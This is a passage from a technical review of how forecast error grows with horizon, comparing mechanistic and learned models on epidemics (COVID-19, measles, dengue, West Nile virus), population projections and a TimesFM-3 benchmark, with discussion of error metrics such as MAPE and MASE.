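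A modest change in behaviour can cause a large forecast error after a few weeks. Suppose each case infects 1.5 others at the forecast origin, and people then cut their contacts by a fifth, which lowers the number to 1.2. With the stage lengths of the London model, the weekly growth in infections falls from 66% to 24%. If a model keeps using 1.5, the ratio of its forecast to the actual count grows by about 34% a week, so after four weeks the forecast is more than three times the actual count.

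Forecasters can re-estimate their parameters at each new origin, but they still have to make assumptions about the weeks ahead, and many assume that nothing will change. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) lists the assumptions behind dozens of models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many teams in a common format. Some mechanistic, machine-learning and time-series models assumed that current interventions would continue. Few teams tried to anticipate changes, though one mechanistic model assumed that contacts would rise as states reopened. Even the model in *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* holds mobility, indoor contacts and reporting rates at the values known at the origin.

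Irregular case reporting also adds to forecast error. Chharia and colleagues note that some US counties published several days of cases at once, which looked like a sudden outbreak. To score well, a forecaster therefore had to predict how health departments would report cases as well as how the virus would spread.

### London's first COVID-19 wave

Rama and colleagues tested their two models on London's weekly deaths from February to July 2020. The first forecasts used data from just before Britain's first lockdown. Deaths peaked in the week of 12 April. The team gave neither model information about interventions or mobility, in order to compare the two approaches in a minimal, shared setting.

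The table gives each model's errors, normalised by persistence:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast origins | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | |
| MAE, neural network | 2.12 | 2.21 | 2.64 | 2.85 | 2.53 |
| MAE, mechanistic model | 2.03 | 2.88 | 4.03 | 4.34 | 3.58 |
| RMSE, neural network | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.89 | 3.34 | 2.93 |
| RMSE, mechanistic model | 2.46 | 3.76 | 5.13 | 5.71 | 4.95 |

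At week 1 the mechanistic model had a 4% lower MAE than the network. By week 4 its normalised MAE had risen by 113%, compared with 34% for the network. Normalised RMSE rose by 132% for the mechanistic model and 67% for the network. Both models did worse than persistence at every step, although they had easily beaten it on the simulated epidemics.

The baseline's own error also grows with the horizon, so the errors in deaths must have grown faster than these ratios. The overall scores again give an estimate of how much faster. If the baseline's error never falls from one week to the next, its week-4 error must be between 2.6 and 3.4 times its week-1 error to fit the table. In deaths per week, the network's MAE therefore rose roughly fourfold and the mechanistic model's roughly sixfold.

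Part of that rise comes from having fewer origins at longer horizons. The three origins missing at week 4 are in late June and July, when deaths were close to zero, and leaving them out exaggerates the growth of the error measured in deaths by up to 20%. The normalised errors hardly change, because leaving out those origins also raises the baseline's average error.

The columns also cover different parts of the wave. The week-1 forecasts start with the week of 22 March, but the week-4 forecasts start with the peak week, so a model that extended the early growth too far had its largest errors at the longest horizon.

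After the first origin, both models' forecasts during the growth phase and around the peak were about twice the actual deaths at week 1 and four to seven times the actual deaths at weeks 3 and 4. The network overestimated deaths by less than the mechanistic model did. After the peak, the network's forecasts fell too slowly, and the mechanistic model's were closer to the actual deaths. The network has the better average because the largest errors, in numbers of deaths, came from the few origins before and around the peak.

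Rama and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the network is flexible enough to follow an epidemic that departs from the equations. A reason to doubt this is that they did not retrain the network on London's data, so its forecasts should stay close to solutions of those equations.

The two models also differ in the delay before a death enters the official count. The delay is the same for every death in the mechanistic model, but it varies in the network's equations, and some deaths take much longer than average. The network's forecasts had a flatter peak and a slower decline than the mechanistic model's, and a varying delay has both effects. The methods for estimating the parameters also differed. Running both models with the same delay and the same estimation method would show how much of the difference in error growth comes from the network itself.

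A second test used only the last five weeks of data before each origin. The network's normalised MAE rose with horizon from 1.77 to 2.65 (50%), and the mechanistic model's rose from 1.87 to 4.24 (127%), so the difference in growth does not depend on the longer data window. The network's errors were lower at every step than in the main test, but they grew by a larger percentage because the week 1 error had fallen the most.

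The London results are weak evidence about learned models in general. They come from a single wave with only about four forecast origins before the peak, successive forecasts overlap, and the network is a hybrid. Error might have grown much more slowly in a mechanistic model that included the lockdown, but Rama and colleagues did not test one.

### Measles in English and Welsh towns

Measles before vaccination is easier to forecast far ahead. In large English cities, epidemics came in regular cycles, often every two years, as births replaced the children who had become immune. In *Deep neural networks for endemic measles dynamics*, Madden, Jin and colleagues (2024) forecast cases in 1,452 towns and cities from 2 weeks to 2 years ahead, using records from 1944 to 1965 divided into two-week periods.

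Their mechanistic model, TSIR, keeps a running account of susceptible people. If $I_t$ is the number of cases in a period, $S_t$ the number of susceptible people and $B_t$ the number of births, then

$$E[I_{t+1}] = \beta_{t+1} I_t^{\alpha} S_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = S_t + B_{t+1} - I_{t+1}$$

The transmission rate $\beta$ varies with the season, and $\alpha$ adjusts for how people mix. The team fitted TSIR separately to each town, using up to five years of data before each forecast origin, and iterated it one period at a time.

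The learned model was a set of neural networks, one for each horizon. The inputs were a town's past cases, births and population, and past cases in the ten nearest towns and the seven largest cities. The training data ended in 1961, and the test data ran up to 1965. The researchers measured RMSE on the logarithm of cases, rescaled within each town so that large cities did not dominate.

| Horizon | Small towns | Large cities |
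|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 weeks | network clearly better | about equal |
| More than 8 weeks | network better | network better, by a wider margin |

The network's advantage grew with the horizon and was largest for forecasts from six months to two years ahead. It was stable when the researchers ended the training data in 1960 or 1962 instead.

Three features of the design favoured the network. The network forecast each horizon directly, while TSIR forecast iteratively and needed 52 steps to reach two years, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the model type from that of the forecasting strategy. The network also received data from other towns. This probably explains much of its short-range lead in small towns, where measles often died out and returned from a city. Finally, Madden and colleagues chose the network's size and the number of past values separately for each horizon to minimise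 error on the test data, which makes its scores somewhat too good.

Two years is also one epidemic cycle in many large cities, so repeating the cases from two years earlier would have been a useful baseline. The comparison did not include it.

The network was less successful when the epidemic cycle changed. After the baby boom of the late 1940s, measles epidemics in London switched from every year to every two years. A network trained only on the very few years of data from before 1948 predicted much of the new seasonal pattern up to eight weeks ahead, but it predicted the size of outbreaks poorly, especially at longer horizons.

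Combining the two approaches reduced error at long range. Madden and colleagues trained a physics-informed neural network to forecast London's measles cases two years ahead. Its MAE was 531 cases when it estimated the number of susceptible people itself and 380 when it used TSIR's estimates. Using TSIR's estimates also raised the network's estimate of the basic reproduction number from 5.7 to 26.8. The second value is broadly in line with other research on measles.

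### Dengue and West Nile virus

A learned model can be competitive with little data, but a simple statistical model can still beat it. *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals* (Sesay, Ngunyi and Imboga, 2026) compared four types of model on ten years of monthly cases in Freetown, Sierra Leone. The city averaged about 20 cases a month and had none in 18% of months, so percentage errors would not have worked.

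They used the log score instead, which is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual count. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better. Each column of the table covers the same 32 forecasts for every model.

| Model | Kind | Strategy | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INGARCH | statistical count model | iterated | −3.72 | −3.58 | −3.60 |
| BiLSTM | recurrent neural network | direct | −3.77 | −3.98 | −3.66 |
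| Regression | statistical count model | direct | −4.12 | −3.80 | −4.16 |
| Renewal | mechanistic | iterated | −3.88 | −4.11 | −4.15 |

INGARCH, which predicts each month's count from the previous count, its own previous prediction and the season, had the best score at every horizon. On a larger set of 63 forecasts that both models made, it also beat the neural network at every horizon, and the differences were statistically significant.

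Only the mechanistic model's score worsened at every step. By the third month, the neural network gave the actual count a probability that was, on geometric average, about 1.6 times as high as the renewal model's. But the neural network's score worsened in the second month and recovered in the third, which suggests that 32 forecasts are too few to show a reliable curve.

The renewal model also represents very little of how dengue spreads. It multiplies a weighted average of the last three months' cases by a reproduction number that depends only on the time of year, and it includes neither mosquitoes nor immunity. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence against more detailed mechanistic models.

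*Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (Oshinubi, Covington and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed models on 15 years of West Nile virus data from Maricopa County, Arizona. The virus circulates between birds and mosquitoes, and mosquitoes also infect people. All four models were mechanistic and differed in whether they included birds and weather. The baseline was a forecast based on data from past years.

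The researchers used the weighted interval score, which penalises both wide prediction intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. The median score for the number of mosquitoes was about 20 to 40% worse at two weeks than at one, while the score for human cases changed only modestly. The researchers forecast the cumulative number of human cases, most of which have often already occurred when the forecast is made, so a slow rise in error does not mean that new infections are easy to predict.

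All four models fitted past data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. For the share of infected mosquitoes, the two models without birds did worse than the baseline in every one of the 15 years. The model with both birds and weather was about level with the baseline at one week and worse at two. It was therefore not possible to tell from the fit to past data that an important process was missing. For human cases, all four models usually beat the baseline, so the simplest one would have been enough.

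The study included no learned model, so it cannot show whether error grows faster in learned or mechanistic models. In live use, the models that include weather would also need weather forecasts, which Oshinubi and colleagues describe as reliable only up to about ten days ahead.

### Evidence from forecast hubs and similar comparisons

Forecast hubs cover far more models than any single study. Chharia and colleagues found that most models in the US hub had a MAPE of just under 25% for case forecasts one week ahead and about 50% four weeks ahead. Over the whole period, about two-thirds of the models did worse than persistence at four weeks.

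The averages for the two main kinds of model differed little in the first three waves. The table gives the MAPE four weeks ahead:

| Period | Mechanistic | Machine learning | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2020 | 31% | 32% | 31% |
| September 2020–mid-February 2021 | 45% | 44% | 37% |
| Mid-February–July 2021 | 63% | 63% | 74% |
| Late July 2021–mid-January 2022 | 92% | 44% | 47% |

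The 92% average error in the last wave is hard to interpret. Chharia and colleagues say the model averages cover only models that beat a baseline, but both of their baselines had errors below 50% in that wave, so such models could not average 92%. The average may include models that did not beat a baseline. The models also did not all forecast the same weeks. One machine-learning model had a MAPE of only 5%, but its forecasts stopped after the second wave and covered a short period in which cases did not change direction.

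*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* analyses 181,851 forecasts by 47 models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, from March 2021 to March 2023. Some kinds of model had better raw scores than others, but little systematic difference remained between mechanistic, partly mechanistic and statistical models after the researchers accounted for the horizon, the country and the state of the epidemic. Models built for a single country did slightly better than those that covered several.

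This adjustment matters because teams chose what to forecast. According to *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, 29 models forecast German cases one week ahead, but only 12 ever made four-week forecasts for Liechtenstein. A team can therefore get a better raw average by choosing easier targets. But the adjusted result only describes average accuracy, and two kinds of model with the same average could still have error curves that cross.

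Smaller comparisons do show such crossings. *An ensemble n-sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic trajectories* applied two approaches to US COVID-19 data. The first modeled the epidemic as a sum of overlapping waves that each grow and then level off, and combined the four best versions of this model. The second was ARIMA, an autoregressive model.

| MAE | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days | Rise |
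|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping waves | 513 | 539 | 580 | 13% |
| ARIMA | 467 | 529 | 592 | 27% |

ARIMA was 9% more accurate than the wave model at 10 days, but its error grew faster, and by 30 days it was 2% less accurate. The wave model has no equations for infection, but its assumption that growth must slow down plays a similar role to the falling number of susceptible people in a mechanistic model. In the outbreaks simulated by Béchade and colleagues, the errors of autoregressive models also grew faster than those of most mechanistic models.

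The opposite order can also occur. In *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases using inter- and intra-county proxies*, a machine-learning model of US counties had a higher MAE than the US hub's combined forecast at one and two weeks, but a lower MAE at three and four weeks. The combined forecast averages 32 models of several kinds, and the test covered only 14 forecast dates.

For Ebola in Sierra Leone, *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* found that a partly mechanistic model gave more reliable probabilities than simple alternatives up to three weeks ahead. An autoregressive model was reliable at one week but not beyond. The best version of the partly mechanistic model that the researchers tried kept transmission constant at its latest estimated value.

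Seasonal diseases can remain predictable for longer. *Infectious disease forecasting to support public health* tested a statistical model and two learned ones on malaria and diarrhoeal diseases in Mozambique. All three beat the historical average at two, four and eight weeks. At 16 weeks some were only about as good as that average, as expected when recent data no longer improve the forecast. The three models had similar accuracy, so the horizon affected error more than the choice of model did.

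### The phase of the epidemic

The timing of a forecast can matter as much as its horizon. In the US hub, typical errors doubled between one and four weeks ahead. The error of four-week persistence forecasts ranged from 31% to 74% across the four waves.

A simple calculation shows how the phase causes such differences. If cases grow by a factor of $e^{0.3}$ each week, or 35%, the persistence forecast is 70% too low after four weeks. If they shrink by the same factor each week, it is 232% too high. Around the peak, its error can be close to zero. The MAPE of any model that reacts too slowly therefore depends heavily on how many of its forecasts fall in a decline. This probably contributed to the high errors in the third US wave, when cases were falling much of the time.

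The phase of an epidemic can also change which model is better, as it did in London before and after the peak. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* measured how each model affected combined forecasts of COVID-19. One experimental growth-rate model increased the combined forecasts' error by up to 50% around December, as pressure on hospitals approached its peak, but performed better than average towards the end of the season. Averaging over the whole winter would hide both results.

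In Maricopa County, the mechanistic forecasts of human West Nile cases did worse than the baseline in February, started to beat it around May, and beat it by the most in December, when the models had a season's data to fit. In Freetown, the neural network and INGARCH both scored best around March and April and did worse in the middle of the year, although each calendar month had only five or six forecasts.

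Learned models also forecast less well when a whole period differs from the past. Kuan (2026), in *Predictive Modeling of Enterovirus Hospital Burden Using Machine Learning*, trained a random forest on Taiwanese hospital admissions from 2008 to 2018 and forecast one week ahead. For 2019, the RMSE was 34 admissions, or 20% of the weekly average. For 2019 to 2022, when COVID-19 measures also suppressed other infections, the RMSE fell to 23 but rose to 35% of the weekly average, because admissions fell proportionally much more.

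The European hub analysis is the best evidence that the state of the epidemic explains more of the apparent differences than the kind of model does. But it adjusted for only some of the factors that make a forecast difficult, and much of the variation between individual models remained unexplained. Two models of the same kind can differ as much as the West Nile models with and without birds, and two models can have similar average errors even when one is more accurate before a peak and the other after it. To choose a model for the next four weeks, a health department would need each model's error at each week ahead, measured in earlier periods in the same phase and over enough separate epidemics to make the comparison reliable.

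## Population projections

Demographers have checked their forecasts against later censuses and population registers for decades. They usually measure errors in percentages, because planners need to compare villages with cities and a town's population is almost never close to zero. Many studies report both the MAPE and the MPE (which demographers call the MALPE) at each horizon, showing how the size and direction of errors change over 10, 20 or 30 years.

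### Cohort-component projections and trend extrapolation

Most official projections use the cohort-component method, a mechanistic model that rests on simple bookkeeping:

$$P_{t+1} = P_t + B - D + I - O$$

Here $P$ is the population, $B$ and $D$ are births and deaths during the year, and $I$ and $O$ are the numbers of people who move in and out. *Evaluating Forecast Error in State Population Projections Using Census 2000 Counts* (Campbell, 2002) describes how the US Census Bureau applied the method to the states. The Bureau divided each state's population by age, sex and ethnic origin, and used survival rates to carry each group forward one year. It then accounted for moves between states, added immigrants, subtracted emigrants, and applied birth rates to women of childbearing age. Each year's result was the starting point for the next, so the forecast is iterated.

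Errors in a population projection come from the starting population and from the rates the forecaster assumes for future years. The bookkeeping that applies those rates to the population cannot be wrong, unlike the equations of an epidemic model.

Trend extrapolation uses only past totals. The linear version adds the same number of people each year as in a past base period of $y$ years:

$$\hat{P}_{t+h} = P_t + \frac{h}{y}\left(P_t - P_{t-y}\right)$$

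The exponential trend continues the percentage growth instead. If a county grew from 20,000 to 30,000 people over 20 years, the linear trend gives 40,000 after another 20 years and the exponential trend gives 45,000. Both are very simple learned models, since their growth comes entirely from past data.

### Absolute error by horizon

The largest test of trend extrapolation covers 2,482 US counties, 79% of the total, whose boundaries hardly changed during the twentieth century. Rayer (2008), in *Population Forecast Errors*, used earlier censuses to project later ones, which gave these results with a 20-year base period:

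| | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend, MAPE | 10.5% | 19.7% | 31.0% |
| Linear trend, MPE | −1.6% | −3.2% | −5.2% |
| Exponential trend, MAPE | 11.7% | 27.2% | 79.7% |
| Exponential trend, MPE | +2.1% | +10.0% | +53.2% |

The linear trend's MAPE is almost exactly proportional to the horizon. Smith and Sincich (1991), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Length of Forecast Horizon*, applied two simple methods to data for US states from 1900 to 1980 and found a linear or nearly linear relationship between error and horizon in most cases.

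One would expect a lasting error in the growth rate to make forecast error grow in proportion to the horizon. If half the projections used a rate 0.01 per year too high and half used one 0.01 too low, the formula $e^{\delta h}$ would give a MAPE of 10.0% at 10 years, 20.1% at 20 and 30.5% at 30, close to Rayer's figures. If the growth-rate errors were independent from one decade to the next, the MAPE would grow roughly with the square root of the horizon, from 10.5% at 10 years to only about 18% at 30.

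The National Research Council (2000), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections*, examined United Nations and World Bank population projections for whole countries. The starting populations were wrong by about 3% on average, because many countries lacked recent censuses. The mean absolute error of the projections was just under 5% at five years, rose by about 2.5 percentage points with every further five years, and reached 17% at 30 years. The starting error explained at least 60% of the bias in five-year projections but only about 10% in 30-year ones.

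A steadily rising error doesn't show whether the trend was worth using. Rayer (2004), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Trend Extrapolation Methods for Population Projections*, included a persistence baseline. These are the median absolute percentage errors for the same counties between 1930 and 2000:

| | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 7.9% | 14.9% | 24.9% | 31.9% | 35.4% |
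| Persistence | 9.5% | 17.2% | 24.0% | 29.6% | 35.1% |
| Average of seven methods | 7.3% | 13.5% | 21.9% | 27.1% | 30.1% |

The linear trend beat persistence by 17% at 10 years but was slightly worse from 30 years on. A past trend is therefore useful for a decade or two, after which growth has usually changed too much. The average of seven methods, including persistence, had the lowest error at every horizon because the methods' errors partly offset each other.

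### Bias and the year of the projection

In the county results, the linear trend's signed error also seems to grow in proportion to the horizon. But the exponential trend's signed error has the opposite sign for the same counties, and Smith and Sincich found no consistent relationship between bias and horizon.

Rayer attributes most of the bias to the year a projection starts. Ten-year projections from 1970 and 1990 were too low on average, and those from 1980 were too high, whatever the length of the base period. The median county grew faster in the 1970s than in any other decade of the century. Trends fitted to earlier decades underestimated that growth, while trends fitted to data that included the 1970s extended it into the following decade.

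The averages at long horizons also give extra weight to target years near the end of the century, when many counties grew faster than their past trends. In a different century, the bias could have been positive and grown with the horizon. Adding more places would not solve this problem, because counties projected from the same year share the same national changes.

### Place size and past growth

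An average over all counties also hides large differences between growing and shrinking places. The table shows Rayer's results for linear projections 20 years ahead:

| Population change per decade in the base period | MAPE | MPE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of more than 15% | 49.1% | −48.9% |
| Loss of 5 to 15% | 18.3% | −13.6% |
| Between −5% and +5% | 14.2% | −2.0% |
| Gain of 5 to 15% | 17.3% | +2.2% |
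| Gain of 15 to 30% | 20.9% | +4.4% |
| Gain of more than 30% | 30.6% | +5.1% |

Absolute error was highest in the fastest-shrinking and fastest-growing counties, while signed error rose steadily from negative in the former to positive in the latter. Both patterns arise because rapid growth and rapid decline tend to slow down, whereas the linear trend continues them. In the fastest-shrinking counties, the MAPE and the MPE were almost equal in size, so nearly all the error came from projections that were too low. The fastest-growing counties had large errors in both directions.

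Projections were more accurate for larger places. The MAPE at 20 years was 41% for counties with fewer than 2,500 people and 16% for those with more than 100,000. Most of the improvement was among the smaller counties. Rayer found that size made little difference to bias among counties with similar growth. Tayman, Smith and Rayer (2011) describe the same pattern in earlier studies. The National Research Council found a mean absolute error at 20 years of 19% for countries with under a million people and 4% for those with at least 100 million.

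Wilson and colleagues (2018) used such results to estimate a shelf life for local projections, the number of years for which at least 80% of them stay within 10% of the actual population. For the projections they studied, it was 10 years for areas with 10,000 people and 14 years for areas with 150,000.

### Swedish municipalities

Sweden's municipalities make their own projections, mostly with the cohort-component method. *Navigating Demographic Uncertainty* (Amcoff, Niedomysl and Phylactou, 2025) compares projections from 26 of the largest municipalities with the population register for 2010 to 2022. The table splits each MAPE into the parts due to over-forecasts and under-forecasts, using the formulas for $P$ and $N$ given earlier.

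| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 1.79% | 3.29% |
| MPE | +0.28% | −2.17% |
| Part from over-forecasts ($P$) | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Part from under-forecasts ($N$) | 0.8 points | 2.7 points |

The MPE understates the typical error of the five-year projections because over- and under-forecasts nearly cancelled out. In a municipality of 114,000 people, the median size in the study, the MPE of 0.28% is about 320 people, but the average absolute error of 1.79% is about 2,000.

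The MAPE slightly less than doubled between years 5 and 10, but it does not show that the errors shifted towards under-forecasting. The part of the MAPE from under-forecasts more than tripled, while the part from over-forecasts fell. The Swedish-language version of the study, *Hur träffsäkra är svenska kommunala befolkningsprognoser*, reports that 74% of the ten-year projections were too low. These figures imply that the low projections missed by 3.7% on average and the high ones by 2.2%.

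The two horizons also cover different sets of projections, with 293 for the first year but only 67 for the tenth. Those 67 had to start early in the period for the outcome to be known. Immigration to Sweden rose until 2016, so these early projections may have been too low because of when they started. However, Amcoff and colleagues cite a 2009 study of US counties that also found positive bias in the early years of projections and negative bias in the last.

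Averaging over horizons almost completely hides the change of sign. Amcoff and colleagues give yearly errors for a smaller set of projections that include age groups. Over all 1,053 combinations of projection and horizon in that set, the MPE is −0.1% and the MAPE is 1.5%. The late horizons have fewer projections, so giving each of the ten horizons equal weight changes these to −0.4% and 1.9%. A planner could not tell from either MPE that the projections in this set were 2.9% too low on average by year 10.

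Errors also cancelled within the projections. In the 22 ten-year projections that reported the components separately, forecasts of people moving in were 19.6% too low on average, and forecasts of people moving out were 16.2% too low. Every one of these forecasts was too low, since the MAPE was the same size as the MPE in both cases. But the total populations had a MAPE of only 3.8%, because underestimating arrivals lowers the projected total while underestimating departures raises it.

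The error curve for the total was nearly straight, but the curves for its components had different shapes. The MAPE for arrivals rose from 5.2% in the first year to 19.6% in the tenth, while for deaths it stayed between 3.9% and 4.9%. For births it rose from 4.3% to 12.6% in the sixth year and then fell to 9.9%, though the later figures cover fewer projections.

Service planners also need the errors by age. After ten years, forecasts of the number of children under one were 8.0% too high on average, while those for people aged 25 to 44 were 6.2% too low.

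The Swedish ten-year MAPE is less than a third of the 10.5% for US counties, but this doesn't show that the cohort-component method is better, because the Swedish places are much larger than most US counties, the periods differ, and municipal forecasters often know about planned housing.

### The dispute over the MAPE

Some demographers argue that a few places with extreme errors inflate the MAPE and make projections look worse than they usually are. *The Accuracy of Hamilton–Perry Population Projections for Census Tracts* (Baker, Swanson and Tayman, 2021) found that extreme errors in fewer than 1% of cases largely explained the high MAPEs of a simplified cohort-component method for US neighbourhoods.

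In 2000, Swanson, Tayman and Barr proposed MAPE-R as an alternative to the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). It raises each absolute percentage error to a power that makes the distribution as symmetrical as possible, averages the results, and converts that average back to a percentage. Suppose five places have errors of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 40%. The MAPE is 10.2%, although four of the five errors are 4% or less. With a power of 0.3, the converted average is 5.6%. The median is 3%, but it would still be 3% if the largest error were 400%.

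Campbell applied MAPE-R to projections of state populations for the 2000 census, made about five years earlier. Series A and B are Census Bureau projections with different assumptions about migration between states.

| | Series A | Series B | Linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 2.63% | 2.44% | 2.54% |
| MAPE-R | 2.24% | 2.06% | 2.00% |

Series B has the lowest MAPE, and the linear trend has the lowest MAPE-R. Large misses in a few places, including 11.4% in the District of Columbia, raise the trend's MAPE. But the two methods differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point on either measure, so neither measure gives a strong reason to choose one method over the other.

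In *Population forecast accuracy*, Rayer (2007) tested the criticism on a century of data for US counties by comparing the MAPE with the median and another measure that limits the effect of outliers. The MAPE was higher than both, exceeding the median by 30 to 40% on average. But the other measures would have fundamentally changed the evaluation of the projections only where extreme outliers made the MAPE meaningless, which Rayer considers rare in practice.

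For example, with a 10-year base period, the exponential trend had a MAPE of 4,489% at 30 years, compared with 33% for the linear trend. If a town grew tenfold in one decade, the exponential trend would project thousandfold growth over the next three. The median error, which Rayer calculated over a somewhat larger set of target years, was about 25% for both methods.

The MAPE of 4,489% is almost useless for judging the error in a typical county, but the median doesn't show how badly the exponential method can fail, which a planner in a fast-growing county needs to know. Reporting the median together with the largest errors, or separate results for places with different past growth, would show both the typical error and these failures.

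### What the record says about kinds of model

Cohort-component projections of total population have been about as accurate as simple trends. Rayer compared official cohort-component projections for 700 counties in ten US states, roughly five years ahead, with an average of five trend methods. The MAPE was 3.5% for the official projections and 3.4% for the trend average.

State projections for the year 2000 allow a rough comparison of error growth. The ranges cover different versions of each method.

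| MAPE for state populations in 2000 | 5 years ahead | 15 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of trends | 2.4–2.5% | 6.5–7.4% | 7.2–7.8% |
| Cohort-component | 2.3–2.5% | 6.0–7.7% | 8.8–10.1% |

The cohort-component projections were less accurate at 25 years, but each column has only one starting date per method. The Census Bureau's projections in the middle column also appear to start from 1988, which would make them about three years shorter than the trends. The table is therefore weak evidence that error grows faster in the mechanistic model.

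Rayer argues that cohort-component and trend projections are similarly accurate because birth, death and migration rates are at least as hard to forecast as the total population. Accounting correctly for births, deaths and migration does not help if the assumed rates are wrong. Planners who need projections by age group must still use the cohort-component method, because a trend in the total does not provide them.

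This record covers a mechanistic model and simple fitted trends, with very little evidence on modern machine learning. *Comparing Artificial Neural Network and Cohort-Component Models for Population Forecasts* (Riiman, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) directly compares the two methods for Alabama's 67 counties, using a neural network designed for sequences. The benchmark was cohort-component projections that CBER (2019), a research centre at the University of Alabama, says it produced in 2001. Preliminary results against the 2010 census favoured the network, but a single target year cannot show which model's error grows faster. *Small-Area Population Forecasting of Shrinking Cities in South Korea*, by Kim and Kim, also compares machine learning with the cohort-component method, for 2020 to 2040. Most of that period is still in the future, so nobody can yet check the long-range projections against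 actual populations.

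## How the choice of score changes rankings

Changing the score can change which model ranks first, even if every forecast stays the same. In the state population projections for 2000, a Census Bureau series had the lowest MAPE, but a linear trend had the lowest MAPE-R. Recent benchmarks apply several scores to the same forecasts, so researchers can trace such reversals to their causes.

### TimesFM-3 against classical methods

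Google released TimesFM-3, a foundation model for time series, on 31 August 2026. Such a model is a neural network trained once on a huge collection of series and then applied to new ones without further training. *Foundation or Formula?* compares it with five classical methods on 7,200 simulated series from nine known processes. The series have 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations, and each method forecasts the next 12 steps.

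The main score is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE over the forecast steps}}{\text{MAE of the naïve forecast within the past data}}$$

MASE divides the model's MAE by the MAE of a naïve forecast, which is the seasonal naïve forecast for seasonal series and persistence for the others. The denominator is the same at every step, so MASE rises in proportion to the model's MAE, unlike an error divided by the baseline's error at the same step.

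One process has a seasonal pattern that drifts over time. The paper reports that MAPE and MASE rank different methods first on these series, and attributes this to MAPE's unequal treatment of over- and under-forecasts. But its MAPE figures average over all four lengths, while its MASE figures are separate for each length. Averaging MASE over the lengths as well removes the disagreement:

| | MASE, 24 obs. | 48 obs. | 96 obs. | 200 obs. | Mean MASE | MAPE, all lengths |
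|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naïve | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 2.36% |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 2.80% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.27 | 2.86% |

Automatic ARIMA has the lowest error at three of the four series lengths but ranks third when errors are averaged across all four. With only 24 monthly observations, or two seasonal cycles, its selection procedure never chose a seasonal model, and its error at that length was large enough to outweigh its lead at the other three.

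The same method has the lowest MAPE and the lowest mean MASE in seven of the eight processes for which MAPE is available. The exception is a process with a trend, where TimesFM-3 has the lowest MAPE by 0.7% and a combination of three classical methods has the lowest mean MASE by 1%. Most of the simulated series stay near 100 with errors of 2 or 3%, which keeps MAPE's distortions small.

The rankings differ much more between scores on intermittent demand, where about 70% of the values are zero. MAPE is undefined for all these series. The table gives three other measures for series of 200 observations, with each method's rank among the six. RMSSE is the squared-error version of MASE.

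| | MASE | RMSSE | Symmetric MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.69 (1st) | 0.80 (5th) | 199% (6th) |
| Persistence | 1.01 (6th) | 0.92 (6th) | 86% (1st) |

TimesFM-3 uses the median of its predicted distribution as its forecast, and here that median is close to zero. The median suits an absolute-error measure such as MASE, but a squared-error measure such as RMSSE favours the mean. When the researchers kept the same predicted distribution but used the average of its nine quantiles as the forecast, the model's RMSSE became as good as that of the best methods, while its MASE worsened to about the level of the classical ones.

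A forecast of zero at every step had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at every length, so TimesFM-3's lead on MASE is no reason to use it for ordering stock. Symmetric MAPE has a different flaw. When the actual value is zero, it gives a forecast of exactly zero a perfect score and any positive forecast the maximum error. This favors persistence, which often repeats an exact zero, over TimesFM-3, which forecasts small positive numbers.

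Even the choice of significance test matters on these series. TimesFM-3 was slightly less accurate than persistence on 65 to 72% of them and much more accurate on some of the rest. A test of the mean difference favoured TimesFM-3 at every length, while a rank-based test found no significant difference.

### The whole path or the final day

Buczyński and colleagues forecast the prices of second-hand phones and laptops in Poland with eleven models, up to a year ahead. They scored the same forecasts over the whole path and on the final day alone. These are some of the resulting ranks:

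| Horizon and measure | Model | Whole path | Final day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days, MAPE | Informer (transformer) | 9th | 1st |
| 90 days, RMSE | TCN (convolutional network) | 11th | 2nd |
| 90 days, RMSE | N-BEATS (neural network) | 1st | 7th |
| 365 days, MAPE | ETS (exponential smoothing) | 3rd | 7th |
| 365 days, MAPE | N-BEATS | 1st | 1st |

Some of these changes reflect tiny differences. On the final day of the year-long forecasts, the models ranked third to seventh all had a MAPE between 29.7% and 30.3%. N-BEATS was clearly the best on both scores. Over the year-long path, its MAPE was 8.5%, compared with 17.5% for persistence. On the final day, it was 12.7%, compared with 29.9% for persistence.

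In the 90-day results, the ranking depended on the combination of error measure and steps scored. On the final day, N-BEATS had a MAPE of 7.1%, compared with 8.9% for persistence. But its RMSE was higher, at 423 zloty compared with 401, because RMSE gives more weight to expensive products and large misses. N-BEATS had the best RMSE over the whole path, but a company choosing a model by final-day RMSE would have rejected it.

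The team also tested whether one model could forecast every horizon by training each model to forecast a full year and scoring it on days 1, 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365. N-BEATS had a MAPE of 6.3% on day 30, compared with 5.2% for the version trained for 30 days, so using one model for every horizon seems to reduce accuracy.

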